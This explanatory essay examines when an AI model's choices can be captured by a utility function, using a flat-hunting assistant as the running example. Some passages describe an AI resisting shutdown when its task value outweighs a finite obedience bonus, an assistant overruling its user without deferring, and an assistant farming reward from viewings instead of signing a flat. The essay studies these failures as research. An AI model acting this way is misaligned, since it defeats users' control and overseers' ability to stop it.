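| Lists chosen | Total in part 1 | Totals in parts 2 and 3 | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.63 | 1 and 1 | 1.56 |
| One right | 0.82 | 0 and 2, in either order | 1.56 |
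| Neither right | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 |

Each scenario is now worth 1.56 if at least one list is right and 0.67 otherwise. To maximise expected utility, the agent must again make as many "this or that" statements true as possible.

### When decisions affect each other in different ways

Many decisions aren't interchangeable, and without symmetry, more utility functions are tractable. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two areas and deciding on forty purchases, such as a bicycle and a parking permit. The value of each purchase depends on the area but not on the other purchases. The assistant can find the best purchases for each area by considering them one at a time, and then compare the two areas. This takes 160 small evaluations, although there are about 2.2 trillion combinations. Camara calls methods like this dynamic choice bracketing.

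The assistant can also handle decisions that are related only within small groups. With 1,024 yes-or-no decisions in groups of about ten, it can try every combination within each group. That is about 105,000 combinations in total, while the number of combinations of all 1,024 decisions has 309 digits.

Camara's general condition is Hadwiger separability. It uses a graph with one point for each decision. Two points are linked unless the utility function is the sum of a part that ignores one decision and a part that ignores the other. Deleting points and merging linked ones can reduce the graph until every remaining point is linked to every other. The largest number of points that can remain is the Hadwiger number. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

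In the example with two areas, the number stays the same however many purchases there are. In the example with groups, it is the size of the largest group. But if all the decisions are interchangeable, either every pair of points is linked or none is, so a symmetric function is Hadwiger separable only if it is additive.

Camara proves that every Hadwiger separable function is tractable to maximise, if it is quick to evaluate and the program gets some advance information that depends only on the size of the problem. Camara's second theorem states that only Hadwiger separable functions are tractable, but it relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

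### Near-optimal choices without a utility function

An agent that can't find the best combination may settle for a good one. Camara proves that for many utility functions, an agent whose choices can be computed efficiently can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best expected utility only if those choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function.

Suppose an investor makes 100 decisions, each between a popular share and a niche share, and values total income at its square root. There are 102 equally likely scenarios. Each niche share pays £1 in a scenario of its own, while all the popular shares pay £1 in the same two scenarios.

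Each popular share is twice as likely to pay as a niche share, so an investor who makes each decision separately buys 100 popular shares. The investor then gets £100 with a probability of 2/102 and otherwise nothing, for an expected utility of 2 × 10 ÷ 102, or about 0.20. The best combination is one popular share and 99 niche shares, which pays £1 in 101 of the 102 scenarios and has an expected utility of about 0.99. With 10,000 decisions and 10,002 scenarios, separate choices would achieve only 2% of the best expected utility.

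Any agent that is both tractable and rational must treat many of its decisions separately, whatever its utility function, so one can construct a menu like this on which it does badly.

A "greedy" program does better. It takes the decisions in order, each time picking the share that adds most to expected utility given the shares it already has. It starts with a popular share. A second popular share would add only 2 × (√2 − 1) ÷ 102, less than the 1/102 from a niche share, so the program picks niche shares from then on and finds the best combination. Camara proves that this method always achieves at least half the best possible expected utility, provided that more income is never worse and that extra income matters less the more one already has.

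The greedy program violates the continuity condition because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. An observer therefore couldn't describe its choices as maximising expected utility, even though at every step it uses the utility function its programmer gave it.

### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

These results depend on unproved conjectures about computation, and one of the conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

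| Result | Assumption | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With symmetry, only additive functions are tractable | P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| Without symmetry, only Hadwiger separable functions are tractable | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | False |
| A tractable, rational agent can't guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result | NP ⊄ P/poly | Unproved |

Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, as did 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll that Camara cites. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved on 28 November. Earlier that week, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have seen VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

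NP ⊄ P/poly is a stronger version of P ≠ NP. It means that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, even if the program gets a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three terms. Under the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm, found by OpenAI, that refutes the hypothesis because its exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. Camara uses the non-uniform hypothesis, which also covers algorithms that are given hints, so an algorithm this fast without a hint refutes it too.

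Camara's second theorem might still be true, but its proof no longer works. Part of the theorem still holds, because Camara also shows that if NP ⊄ P/poly, maximising is intractable whenever the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some fixed power of n, such as √n. The question is unsettled for functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than a logarithm but more slowly than any such power. The published proof about near-optimal choices also uses a bound from the second theorem, but the part that still holds seems to be enough to repair that proof.

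The new algorithm won't help an assistant in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Is the worst case the right test?

Under worst-case analysis, a problem is intractable if every method is too slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. A sensible person might stop it after a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick something reasonable. Camara argues that this is tractable but not rational, since expected utility theory requires the best choice every time. On this view, people who object to worst-case analysis should ask for a looser definition of rationality rather than a different definition of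 tractability.

This reply defends the theorem, but the objection still holds for most of what a programmer would care about. A tenant would probably be happy with an assistant that finds the best combination 99% of the time. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools can often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems, or come close. Camara also notes that tractability doesn't limit an agent's choices from any fixed, finite set of menus, because a program could store the best choice for each. Storing those choices would require the large table that the utility function was meant to replace.

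An earlier result seems to point the other way. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman (2011) studied consumers who buy bundles of goods on a budget. As Camara reports, they proved that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too. So no such record could show that a consumer is solving an intractable problem.

The two results are compatible. Echenique and colleagues ask what could explain a finite number of purchases made without risk, while Camara asks how an agent would choose from every possible menu of lotteries. An assistant that learns from a tenant's past purchases could therefore always pick a tractable function that fits them. But other functions may fit them too, and the tenant's preferences may match one that is harder to maximise.

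### When even one outcome is hard to evaluate

So far, the assistant could evaluate any single outcome quickly. The AI researcher Abram Demski questions this for agents whose goals concern the whole world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", which combines three claims:

- A possible world is a complete physical description of the universe.
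- A rational agent's utility function gives each such world a number.
- A program can compute that number to any desired precision.

One problem is that people value things like beauty rather than particles. If the world is made of quarks, the utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. It also has to change whenever physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories, even if people's values stay the same.

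The other problem is that some simple goals aren't computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as a string with a 0 for every day without a press and a 1 for the day it presses, such as 0001. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then output 10. But if the agent never presses the button, the string is all zeros and the program runs forever. A computable utility function has to give an approximate answer after reading finitely many digits, so it can't depend much on whether something eventually happens.

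### Giving values to events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent gives values to events, such as "the flat is near work", and never has to describe a complete world. The values only have to be consistent when the agent splits an event into cases. If V is value and P is probability, then for any events E and A,

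V(E) = P(A given E) × V(E and A) + P(not A given E) × V(E and not A).

Suppose a tenant values a flat near work at 0.70 and then learns that half of these flats have fast internet. If the tenant values those at 0.80 and the others at 0.60, the average is still 0.70. The tenant could keep adding details this way indefinitely without redefining anything.

The button is also manageable in this framework. Suppose pressing it is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10, and the agent thinks there is a ½ chance that it never presses the button, a ¼ chance that it presses on day 1, ⅛ on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it ever presses falls to ⅓ and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days, the chance is ⅕ and the expected utility is −6. Each update is a short calculation. Pressing now is worth 10, which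 is more than any of these expected utilities, so the agent presses immediately.

The framework does not fully separate values from beliefs. If the share of flats with fast internet rises from 50% to 80%, the value of "a flat near work" rises from 0.70 to 0.76, even though the tenant's tastes haven't changed. There are also far more events than worlds, so no agent could store a value for each event. Demski acknowledges that computing the values can be extremely difficult if the agent's beliefs are complicated.

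He prefers a looser version, based on a theory called logical induction, in which the agent can update its estimates in any way as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets. In the button example, this agent presses the button if it has any doubt that it will press it later. But if waiting brings some real benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

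### Replies to Demski

In a review published with the post, a critic agrees that changing theories of the world are a real problem, but finds at most a hint of a solution in the framework. The framework would still need a language for describing events and a rule for updating their values. In the comments, the critic suggests keeping a utility function but defining it over familiar things such as people. The agent's theory of physics would then only need to explain how those things behave.

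The critic also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable goals, because such goals may leave the agent with no best plan. Valuing events doesn't always avoid the problem either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can check whether the button has been pressed so far. But the probability that it ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute, so the agent can't compute its expected utility.

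Another commenter objects that Demski chose an inconvenient description. If only the button matters, there could be just two worlds, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", and the utility function would be trivial. Demski answers that an agent that hasn't yet pressed the button can't observe which of these is true. He wants the theory to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, in case some human preferences are like this.

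Demski later conceded that the post makes little case against utility functions in general, and shows only that one view of them may have a more useful alternative. That seems right. The flat-hunting assistant, whose utility function takes ten answers about a flat as input, has neither problem.

### Learning approximate values

When maximisation is hard, designers usually have a program learn approximate values. In the earlier example of the tenant in a hotel, waiting on the day before the deadline was worth 0.825. A program that doesn't know the odds can start with a guess, such as 0.70, and practise on simulated searches. After each search, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If flat A becomes available in the first search, the result is 0.95 (1 for the flat minus 0.05 for the night in the hotel), and the estimate rises to 0.725. If not, the tenant gets flat B,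 the result is 0.70, and the estimate doesn't change. After many searches, the estimate stays close to 0.825.

When there are too many situations to store an estimate for each, designers train a neural network to predict the value from a description of the situation. These estimates resemble Jeffrey and Bolker's values because they apply to events such as "one day left and no offer for A" rather than complete histories. Demski makes a similar comparison with reinforcement learning in the comments.

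The assistant's choices then no longer match the stored utility function exactly. Flat B is worth 0.75, so while the estimate for waiting is below 0.75, the assistant will sign for B when it should wait. At any moment, the estimates still give a complete and transitive ranking, as any set of numbers does, but that ranking may not be the tenant's. The ranking may also violate the independence condition, because the estimate for a gamble doesn't have to equal the average of the estimates for its outcomes.

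If every estimate is within 0.02 of the true value, the assistant's choice is at most 0.04 worse than the best one. Designers rarely have such a guarantee for a neural network's estimates. The utility function may also be an estimate. For example, a reward model is a network trained on people's comparisons, and its errors add to those in the value estimates.

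## Which preferences have no utility function?

When there are finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. A tenant choosing a flat can fail either condition without being obviously foolish. Strict priorities between features rank every pair of flats consistently, but they can still rule out a utility function when the options include lotteries or features that vary continuously. If the tenant's choice between two flats depends on what else is available, there is no single preference relation for a function to represent.

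### Flats that the tenant can't compare

Suppose the tenant has found two flats at the same rent. The office flat is five minutes from work and has no outdoor space. The garden flat has a large garden and a fifty-minute commute. The tenant has visited both and prefers neither. The tenant may be indifferent, which a utility function can record as a tie, or the flats may be incomparable.

We can tell these cases apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose the landlord of the office flat cuts the rent by £10 a month. The tenant prefers the office flat at the new rent to the same flat at the old rent, since nothing else has changed. If they had been indifferent between the office flat at the old rent and the garden flat, they would now prefer the office flat. If they still prefer neither, they weren't indifferent, so their preferences are incomplete.

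No utility function fits these judgements. A utility function would have to give the cheaper office flat a higher number than the original office flat. If the garden flat's number is no higher than the original's, the function implies that the tenant prefers the cheaper office flat to the garden flat. If it is higher, the function implies that the tenant prefers the garden flat to the original office flat. The tenant has neither preference.

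*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) takes this test from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Whipped cream makes the pie better, but the choice may stay as hard as before. Chang argues that only the taste matters here and the chooser can try both first, so the difficulty doesn't come from not knowing which dessert they like more. She calls such options "on a par" and thinks people can still compare them. They count as incomparable in the decision theorists' sense, though, because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

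The tenant might also answer "neither" because they can't detect small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model this separately from conflicts between values. In the first model, a person has a single scale of value but can't tell apart options close together on it. In the second, the person has two scales that rank the options differently, so looking more carefully wouldn't help.

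### Several utility functions at once

Two utility functions can represent this tenant's preferences if a preference counts only when both agree on it:

| Flat | Function 1, mostly about the commute | Function 2, mostly about outdoor space |
|---|---|---|
| Office flat | 8 | 2 |
| Cheaper office flat | 9 | 3 |
| Garden flat | 3 | 9 |

One flat is at least as good as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high a number. Both functions give the cheaper office flat a higher number than the original, so it is better. One function gives the garden flat a higher number than either office flat and the other gives it a lower number, so it is incomparable with both.

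Any transitive preferences, even incomplete ones, have a set of functions like this. For each flat z, one function assigns 1 to every flat at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x. Conversely, if x scores at least as high as y on every function, it does so on the function for y. That function assigns 1 to y, so it also assigns 1 to x, which means x is at least as good as y.

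In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for incomplete preferences over lotteries. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok fully represented incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

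Such a set can exist only if, whenever a mixture of two lotteries stays at least as good as a third while its proportions approach some limit, the mixture at that limit is also at least as good as the third. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) shows that this condition and independence are together enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, which includes lotteries over any finite set of flats.

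Two functions for 1,024 kinds of flat take only 20,480 bits, but some preferences need many more functions. The construction with one function for each kind of flat takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 bits. A pairwise table whose entries can be "better", "worse", "tied" or "incomparable" takes 1,047,552, so the functions save no space. Evren and Ok (2011) found in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that the conditions for a set of utility functions to exist are surprisingly weak, except when the set has to be finite.

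Incomplete preferences can still have a short description if they follow a pattern. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* gives the example of a car buyer whose rule is "within each make, prefer a more recent car". The database contains a 2002 VW, a 1997 VW and a 1997 Kia. A search returns every car that no other car beats, here the 2002 VW and the Kia. The rule takes one line however many cars there are, but no utility function fits it, because it ranks one VW above the other and ranks neither against the Kia.

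The buyer can also add to the rule after seeing the results. Suppose they realise they prefer a VW to any other make of the same year. The 1997 VW then beats the Kia, and the search returns only the 2002 VW.

### How much of the saving depends on completeness?

Incomplete preferences that follow no pattern take far more space to store than a ranking. Suppose the 1,024 flats are split into two groups of 512, and the tenant can't compare any two flats in the same group. Given one flat from each group, the tenant either prefers the one from the first group or can't compare them. That makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 separate yes-or-no facts. Every combination of answers is transitive, because no flat is both better than one flat and worse than another. So a record that can store any of these combinations needs at least 262,144 bits.

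Allowing every other kind of incomplete preference adds little to this. *The number of finite topologies* (Kleitman and Rothschild, 1970) proves that the base-2 logarithm of the number of topologies on n elements is close to n²/4 for large n. A topology on a finite set is equivalent to a transitive preference relation that may have ties and incomparable options. *Asymptotic enumeration of partial orders on a finite set* (Kleitman and Rothschild, 1975) gives a more precise formula for preferences without ties, which comes to about 263,700 bits for 1,024 flats.

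| What the preferences may include | Bits needed for 1,024 flats |
|---|---|
| A strict ranking only | about 8,769 |
| A ranking with ties | about 9,310 |
| Incomparable flats, but no ties or cycles | about 263,700 |
| Cycles, but no ties or incomparable flats | 523,776 |

Dropping the completeness requirement therefore makes the record about thirty times as large. A single utility function fits in 10,240 bits only because it can't represent most of these preferences. The same count shows that nearly all incomplete preference relations over 1,024 flats need at least 29 utility functions.

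An assistant that stores only one function can still avoid picking a flat when the tenant prefers another one on the market. The earlier recipe scores each flat by counting the flats the tenant likes less. If the tenant prefers one flat to another, the preferred flat gets a higher count, even when other pairs are incomparable, so the assistant only has to pick the flat with the highest count. But the counts also rank the office flat against the garden flat, and the assistant can't tell from the numbers that the tenant doesn't rank these two.

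### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose the tenant treats rents less than £30 apart as the same and takes the larger flat. If the difference is £30 or more, they take the cheaper one. Three flats are on the market:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X | £1,000 | 40 m² |
| Y | £1,025 | 44 m² |
| Z | £1,050 | 48 m² |

The tenant prefers flat Y to flat X and flat Z to flat Y, because each is larger and costs only £25 more. But they prefer X to Z, which costs £50 more than X. These preferences are not transitive, so any utility function must be wrong about at least one of the three pairs. If a program fits a function to the tenant's answers, the pair the function gets wrong may depend on which questions the program asked most often.

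Even the complete pairwise table doesn't determine which flat the assistant should choose when all three are available, since each flat loses to another. The assistant needs an additional rule.

If cycles can take any form, every possible table is a possible set of preferences, so the agent has to store the whole table. But some cyclic preferences, like this tenant's, come from a simple rule that a program could store in a line or two, even though they have no utility function.

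### Should a rational agent have preferences like these?

A common reply is that a utility function doesn't need to store such preferences, because a rational agent wouldn't have them. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave the best-known argument for this, now called the money pump. Suppose the tenant rents X, and a dealer offers to swap it for Y for a £5 fee. The tenant prefers Y, so they pay. For the same reason, they pay another £5 to swap Y for Z, and another £5 to swap Z for X. They are now back in the flat they started with and £15 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

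A tenant who plans ahead can escape this version. They know that if they swapped Y for Z, they would then pay to swap Z for X, which they like less than Y. So they pay for the first swap and refuse the second, which leaves them £5 poorer but in a flat they prefer. Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a dealer who keeps making offers after a refusal can exploit even some agents who plan ahead.

Another answer is that the tenant could refuse to trade in a circle. The money pump shows that a certain series of trades is foolish, and a rule against such trades would prevent the loss without changing any preference. But the tenant's choices would then depend on the rule as well as the preferences, so an assistant would have to store both.

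The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. Suppose the tenant has the office flat at the lower rent. They have no preference between that and the garden flat, so they may swap. They also have no preference between the garden flat and the office flat at its original rent, so they may swap again. If they make both swaps, they pay £10 a month more for the same flat. But their preferences don't require either swap, and the tenant can avoid the loss by never accepting a flat that is worse than one they have already given up.

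This rule takes some memory because the assistant has to record which flats the tenant has given up. It also makes the assistant's next choice depend on the earlier ones. After the first swap, the assistant would turn down the original office flat, as if the tenant preferred the garden flat to it.

The money pump gives a flat-hunting assistant a good reason to point out a cycle in the tenant's preferences and ask about it. The tenant may well decide that ignoring £25 twice was a mistake. But the tenant may struggle to choose between a garden and a short commute without having made any such mistake.

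### Strict priorities

A tenant has lexicographic preferences if any gain in one feature outweighs every gain in the features ranked below it. The rule-based assistant described earlier chooses this way, putting pets first, then closeness to work, then a balcony. Suppose the tenant ranks all ten features like this.

These preferences are complete and transitive, and they have a simple utility function as long as every flat is certain to be available. As with the checklists, the programmer can read each flat's ten answers as a binary number. Allowing pets is then worth 512, which is more than the 511 that the other nine features are worth together.

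Lotteries are harder to represent. Suppose the tenant applies the same priorities to chances, and so always prefers the higher chance of a flat that allows pets. One agency offers a 51% chance of a flat that allows pets but has none of the other nine features, and a 49% chance of a flat with none of the ten. Another offers a 50% chance of a flat with all ten features, and a 50% chance of a flat with everything except permission for pets. The tenant chooses the first offer, but with the binary numbers its expected utility is only about 261, compared with 767 for the second.

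Giving pets a weight above 51,100 would fix this choice. But if the first chance were 50.1% instead of 51%, the weight would have to be above 511,000, and no finite weight works for every difference in probability. These preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition. The tenant prefers a flat that allows pets but has nothing else to a flat with everything except pets, and prefers that to a flat with nothing. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst flats to be worse than the middle one. But this tenant prefers the mixture to the middle flat even when it gives only a one in a million chance of being allowed pets.

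A set of utility functions can't represent these preferences either. As the chance of being allowed pets shrinks towards zero, the mixture stays better than the flat in the middle, but at zero it suddenly becomes worse. McCarthy and colleagues' condition rules out such a jump.

If all probabilities are whole percentages, however, large enough weights do work. The programmer can give the last feature a weight of 1, the one before it 101, then 101², and so on up to 101⁹, which is about a billion billion. A difference of one percentage point in the chance of one feature then outweighs all the later features combined. Each flat's total still fits in 60 bits.

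Features that vary continuously cause a similar problem even without lotteries. Suppose the tenant always takes the larger flat and compares rents only if the sizes are exactly equal. The tenant prefers flats of 50.1, 50.01 and 50.001 m² at £2,000 to a 50 m² flat at £1,000. But at the limit of these sizes, exactly 50 m², the £2,000 flat is worse. Debreu's theorem for infinite sets doesn't apply here because it requires continuous preferences.

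A discontinuous function couldn't represent them either. For each size, the cheapest flat must have a higher utility than the most expensive one, so the utilities for that size span an interval. The intervals for different sizes can't overlap, because every larger flat is better than every smaller one. Each interval contains a fraction, so every size would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 50 and 51 than fractions. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) also uses lexicographic preferences as the case where its method of building utilities from continuous functions fails.

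In practice, the assistant can store size and rent as two separate numbers and compare the sizes first. That record is just as compact as a utility function, but software that expects one number for each option can't use it.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need strict priorities of this kind in order to accept being shut down. They consider a robot that adds a bonus for obeying its shutdown instruction to the value of its tasks. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each task is worth up to 3. With three tasks left, the robot can gain at most 9 by ignoring the instruction, so it obeys. With four, it can gain up to 12, so it may ignore the instruction. Because the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always large enough. With an infinite bonus, the robot would value good and bad ways of doing its tasks equally, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 3. If it stores obedience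 and task value separately and compares obedience first, it both obeys and does its tasks well.

The solution works in a model without chance, where the robot either obeys or doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that once chance is involved, a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority may refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and other systems can make the consequences safe, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But if an action could slightly change the chance that a shutdown succeeds, the robot would have the same problem as the tenant who gives up everything else for a one in a million chance of being allowed pets.

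### When the choice depends on what else is available

Suppose the tenant will share a flat with two friends and gets first choice of bedroom. The rooms measure 14, 11 and 9 m². The tenant would like more space but thinks it rude to take the largest room, so they choose the 11 m² room. If the 14 m² room were already taken, they would choose the 9 m² room. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who follows the same rule with slices of cake.

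A tenant might choose an 11 m² room over a 9 m² room from one menu and the 9 m² room over the 11 m² room from another. A utility function must rank one room higher or rank them equally, so it gets at least one of these choices wrong. The tenant has no fixed preference between the two rooms, so the problem arises before we can ask whether the tenant's preferences are complete or transitive.

Benavoli and colleagues use path independence as a minimal test of rational choice. Path independence requires that choosing in stages gives the same result as choosing from all the options at once. The tenant fails this test. They take the 11 m² room when choosing from all three. But if they first choose between the two smaller rooms, they pick the 9 m² room, and they then prefer it to the largest.

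The programmer can fix this by adding a feature for whether a room is the largest available. Let a room's utility be its size in square metres, minus 10 if it is the largest. The 14, 11 and 9 m² rooms then score 4, 11 and 9, so the 11 m² room wins. Without the 14 m² room, the 11 m² room is the largest and scores only 1, so the 9 m² room wins.

The repair takes little storage because one fact about the menu explains the tenant's behaviour. If a flat's value could depend arbitrarily on the other flats, the assistant would need a number for every flat on every menu, or about 16 billion numbers for thirty flats. Those numbers also wouldn't help it predict choices from a menu that included a new flat.

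Other choices that seem to depend on the menu come from changing beliefs. In a 1957 example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frog legs, and the diner switches to steak, because frog legs, though the diner doesn't want them, suggest that the chef is good. Suppose a good steak has a utility of 1, a bad one 0 and the salmon 0.6. If the chance of a good steak rises from 50% to 80%, the expected utility of ordering steak rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is now more than the salmon's, while the utility of each dish stays the same.

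A tenant may likewise turn down a flat that they can view only from the outside, then accept it after seeing that the agency's other flats are in excellent condition. An assistant that stores utilities separately from beliefs can handle this by raising the probability that the flat is in good condition inside. If it instead tries to fit a single number to each listing, the tenant's two choices will contradict each other.

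### Leaving an AI's objectives incomplete

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes giving AI systems objectives that are deliberately incomplete or uncertain. The argument starts from proofs in ethics that some widely held principles can't all be true together. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known example of the conflict, which we can illustrate with three possible populations:

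- **Small:** a million people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 10.
- **Mixed:** the same million people at 10, plus another million at 2, whose lives are still worth living.
- **Equal:** two million people, all at 7.

Mixed seems at least as good as Small, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive. Equal seems better than Mixed, since it is fairer and its average welfare is 7 instead of 6. But Small seems better than Equal, because a larger population doesn't seem to make up for worse lives. These three judgements form a cycle, so a system with a utility function has to reject at least one.

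One of Eckersley's alternatives is to leave some of the comparisons open. The system has to leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open, because accepting any two judgements rules out the third. For example, if Equal is better than Mixed and Mixed is at least as good as Small, then by transitivity Equal is better than Small, which contradicts the third judgement.

The other option is to assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated, or one in n for a cycle of n judgements.

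If the system gives each ranking utilities and averages them, weighted by the probabilities, it ends up with a single utility function and still rejects one of the judgements. The probabilities are useful if the system uses them in another way, such as to decide when to ask a person before acting on a ranking that is likely to violate a strong moral judgement.

Goodman goes further and concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and that people shouldn't ask it to. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces every outcome to a single number, and options on a par don't fit on such a scale. Following Chang, Goodman thinks that people can resolve hard choices by committing to one option, and that the commitment itself gives them a reason they didn't have before. An observer couldn't have learned this reason from their earlier behaviour.

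Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and should treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions are generally incompatible, even approximately. One requires the algorithm's probability estimates to be equally accurate for both groups, and the other two concern the average scores of good and bad candidates in each group. Goodman argues that several definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before they can build it into the system.

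Incompatible conditions don't by themselves show that the definitions are on a par, since a person can give up one good thing for another and know exactly how much each is worth. The argument also applies only to systems that store a single number. A program with two utility functions, or with Chomicki's rule about cars, can detect that neither option beats the other and leave the decision to a person, which would fit Goodman's view of who should decide.

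Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens if the program doesn't allow incomparable options. Suppose an assistant makes the tenant choose between the office flat and the garden flat, and the tenant decides by weighting the two utility functions from the earlier table. With a weight of 0.6 on the commute function, the office flat scores 5.6 and the garden flat 5.4. If the weight drops to 0.55 the next day, the garden flat wins by 5.7 to 5.3. The tenant keeps changing their answer, and an assistant that assumes a single utility function will treat the changes as mistakes.

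This can lead the assistant to overrule the tenant. Suppose the assistant is certain that the office flat is worth 5.6 and the garden flat 5.4, and it expects the tenant to pick the better one only 60% of the time. Leaving the choice to the tenant is worth 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 5.52, which is less than 5.6, so the assistant signs for the office flat without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain of a person's utilities and believes the person makes mistakes never does best by deferring. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities, it never deferred.

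Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the assistant learn several utility functions. In one demonstration, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover both of a simulated person's utility functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices. This approach prevents the assistant from mistaking a conflict of values for an error. But people also make real errors, and an assistant that was certain of both functions would still overrule someone who made one. So they conclude that the assistant also has to represent its uncertainty about what the person wants.

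## What does a utility function leave out about the person or designer it stands in for?

A designer who gives an assistant the tenant's utility function is using it as a stand-in utility function, one that represents what somebody else wants. The function can predict every choice the tenant would make among the flats they know, including choices between gambles, and still lack facts that the assistant needs.

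### Same ranking, different reasons

Ana and Ben rank all 1,024 kinds of flat in the same order and would accept the same gambles. Both give six points to a flat near work, and all the flats near work happen to be in the old town. Ana gives the points because she wants a short commute, while Ben, who doesn't mind travelling, gives them because he likes the old streets.

Then a railway station opens in a suburb, and the flats beside it are fifteen minutes from the office. Ana gives these flats the same six points as a flat near work, and Ben gives them nothing. An assistant can't infer this difference from their earlier answers, and asking for more comparisons between the old kinds of flat won't help, because Ana and Ben would give the same answers.

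Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences in general record only that one option is better than another, so they give little guidance about options the person has never considered. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way.

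The designer can add the reasons as features, such as commuting time and the age of the street, which takes only two more weights if the utility function is additive. But someone has to think of these features, and there was no obvious need for them before the station opened. Edelman and colleagues argue that utility functions can't hold justifications without "impractically large state spaces". That seems too pessimistic about commuting time, but more convincing for their other examples, such as valuing honesty because it enables trust, where the reason's effect depends on who is listening and what they already know.

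An assistant that lacks the tenant's reasons may also mistake a means for an end. Suppose signing for a flat is worth 100 and viewings matter only because they lead to signing, but the designer gives the assistant 5 for every step it spends on viewings. After signing, the assistant must wait about 1,000 steps before the next search, so signing earns it only about 0.1 per step. If it maximises its average reward, it will arrange viewings forever and never sign. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a small model in which the reward for the means is a twentieth of the reward for the end.

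### Strengths that nobody stated

If a tenant has only ranked flats A, B and C in that order, a programmer who needs numbers has to make up how much the tenant prefers each flat to the next. Scores of 3, 2.5 and 1 would make an assistant take B rather than an even chance of A or C, while scores of 3, 1.5 and 1 would make it take the gamble. The stored numbers don't show whether anyone asked the tenant about gambles.

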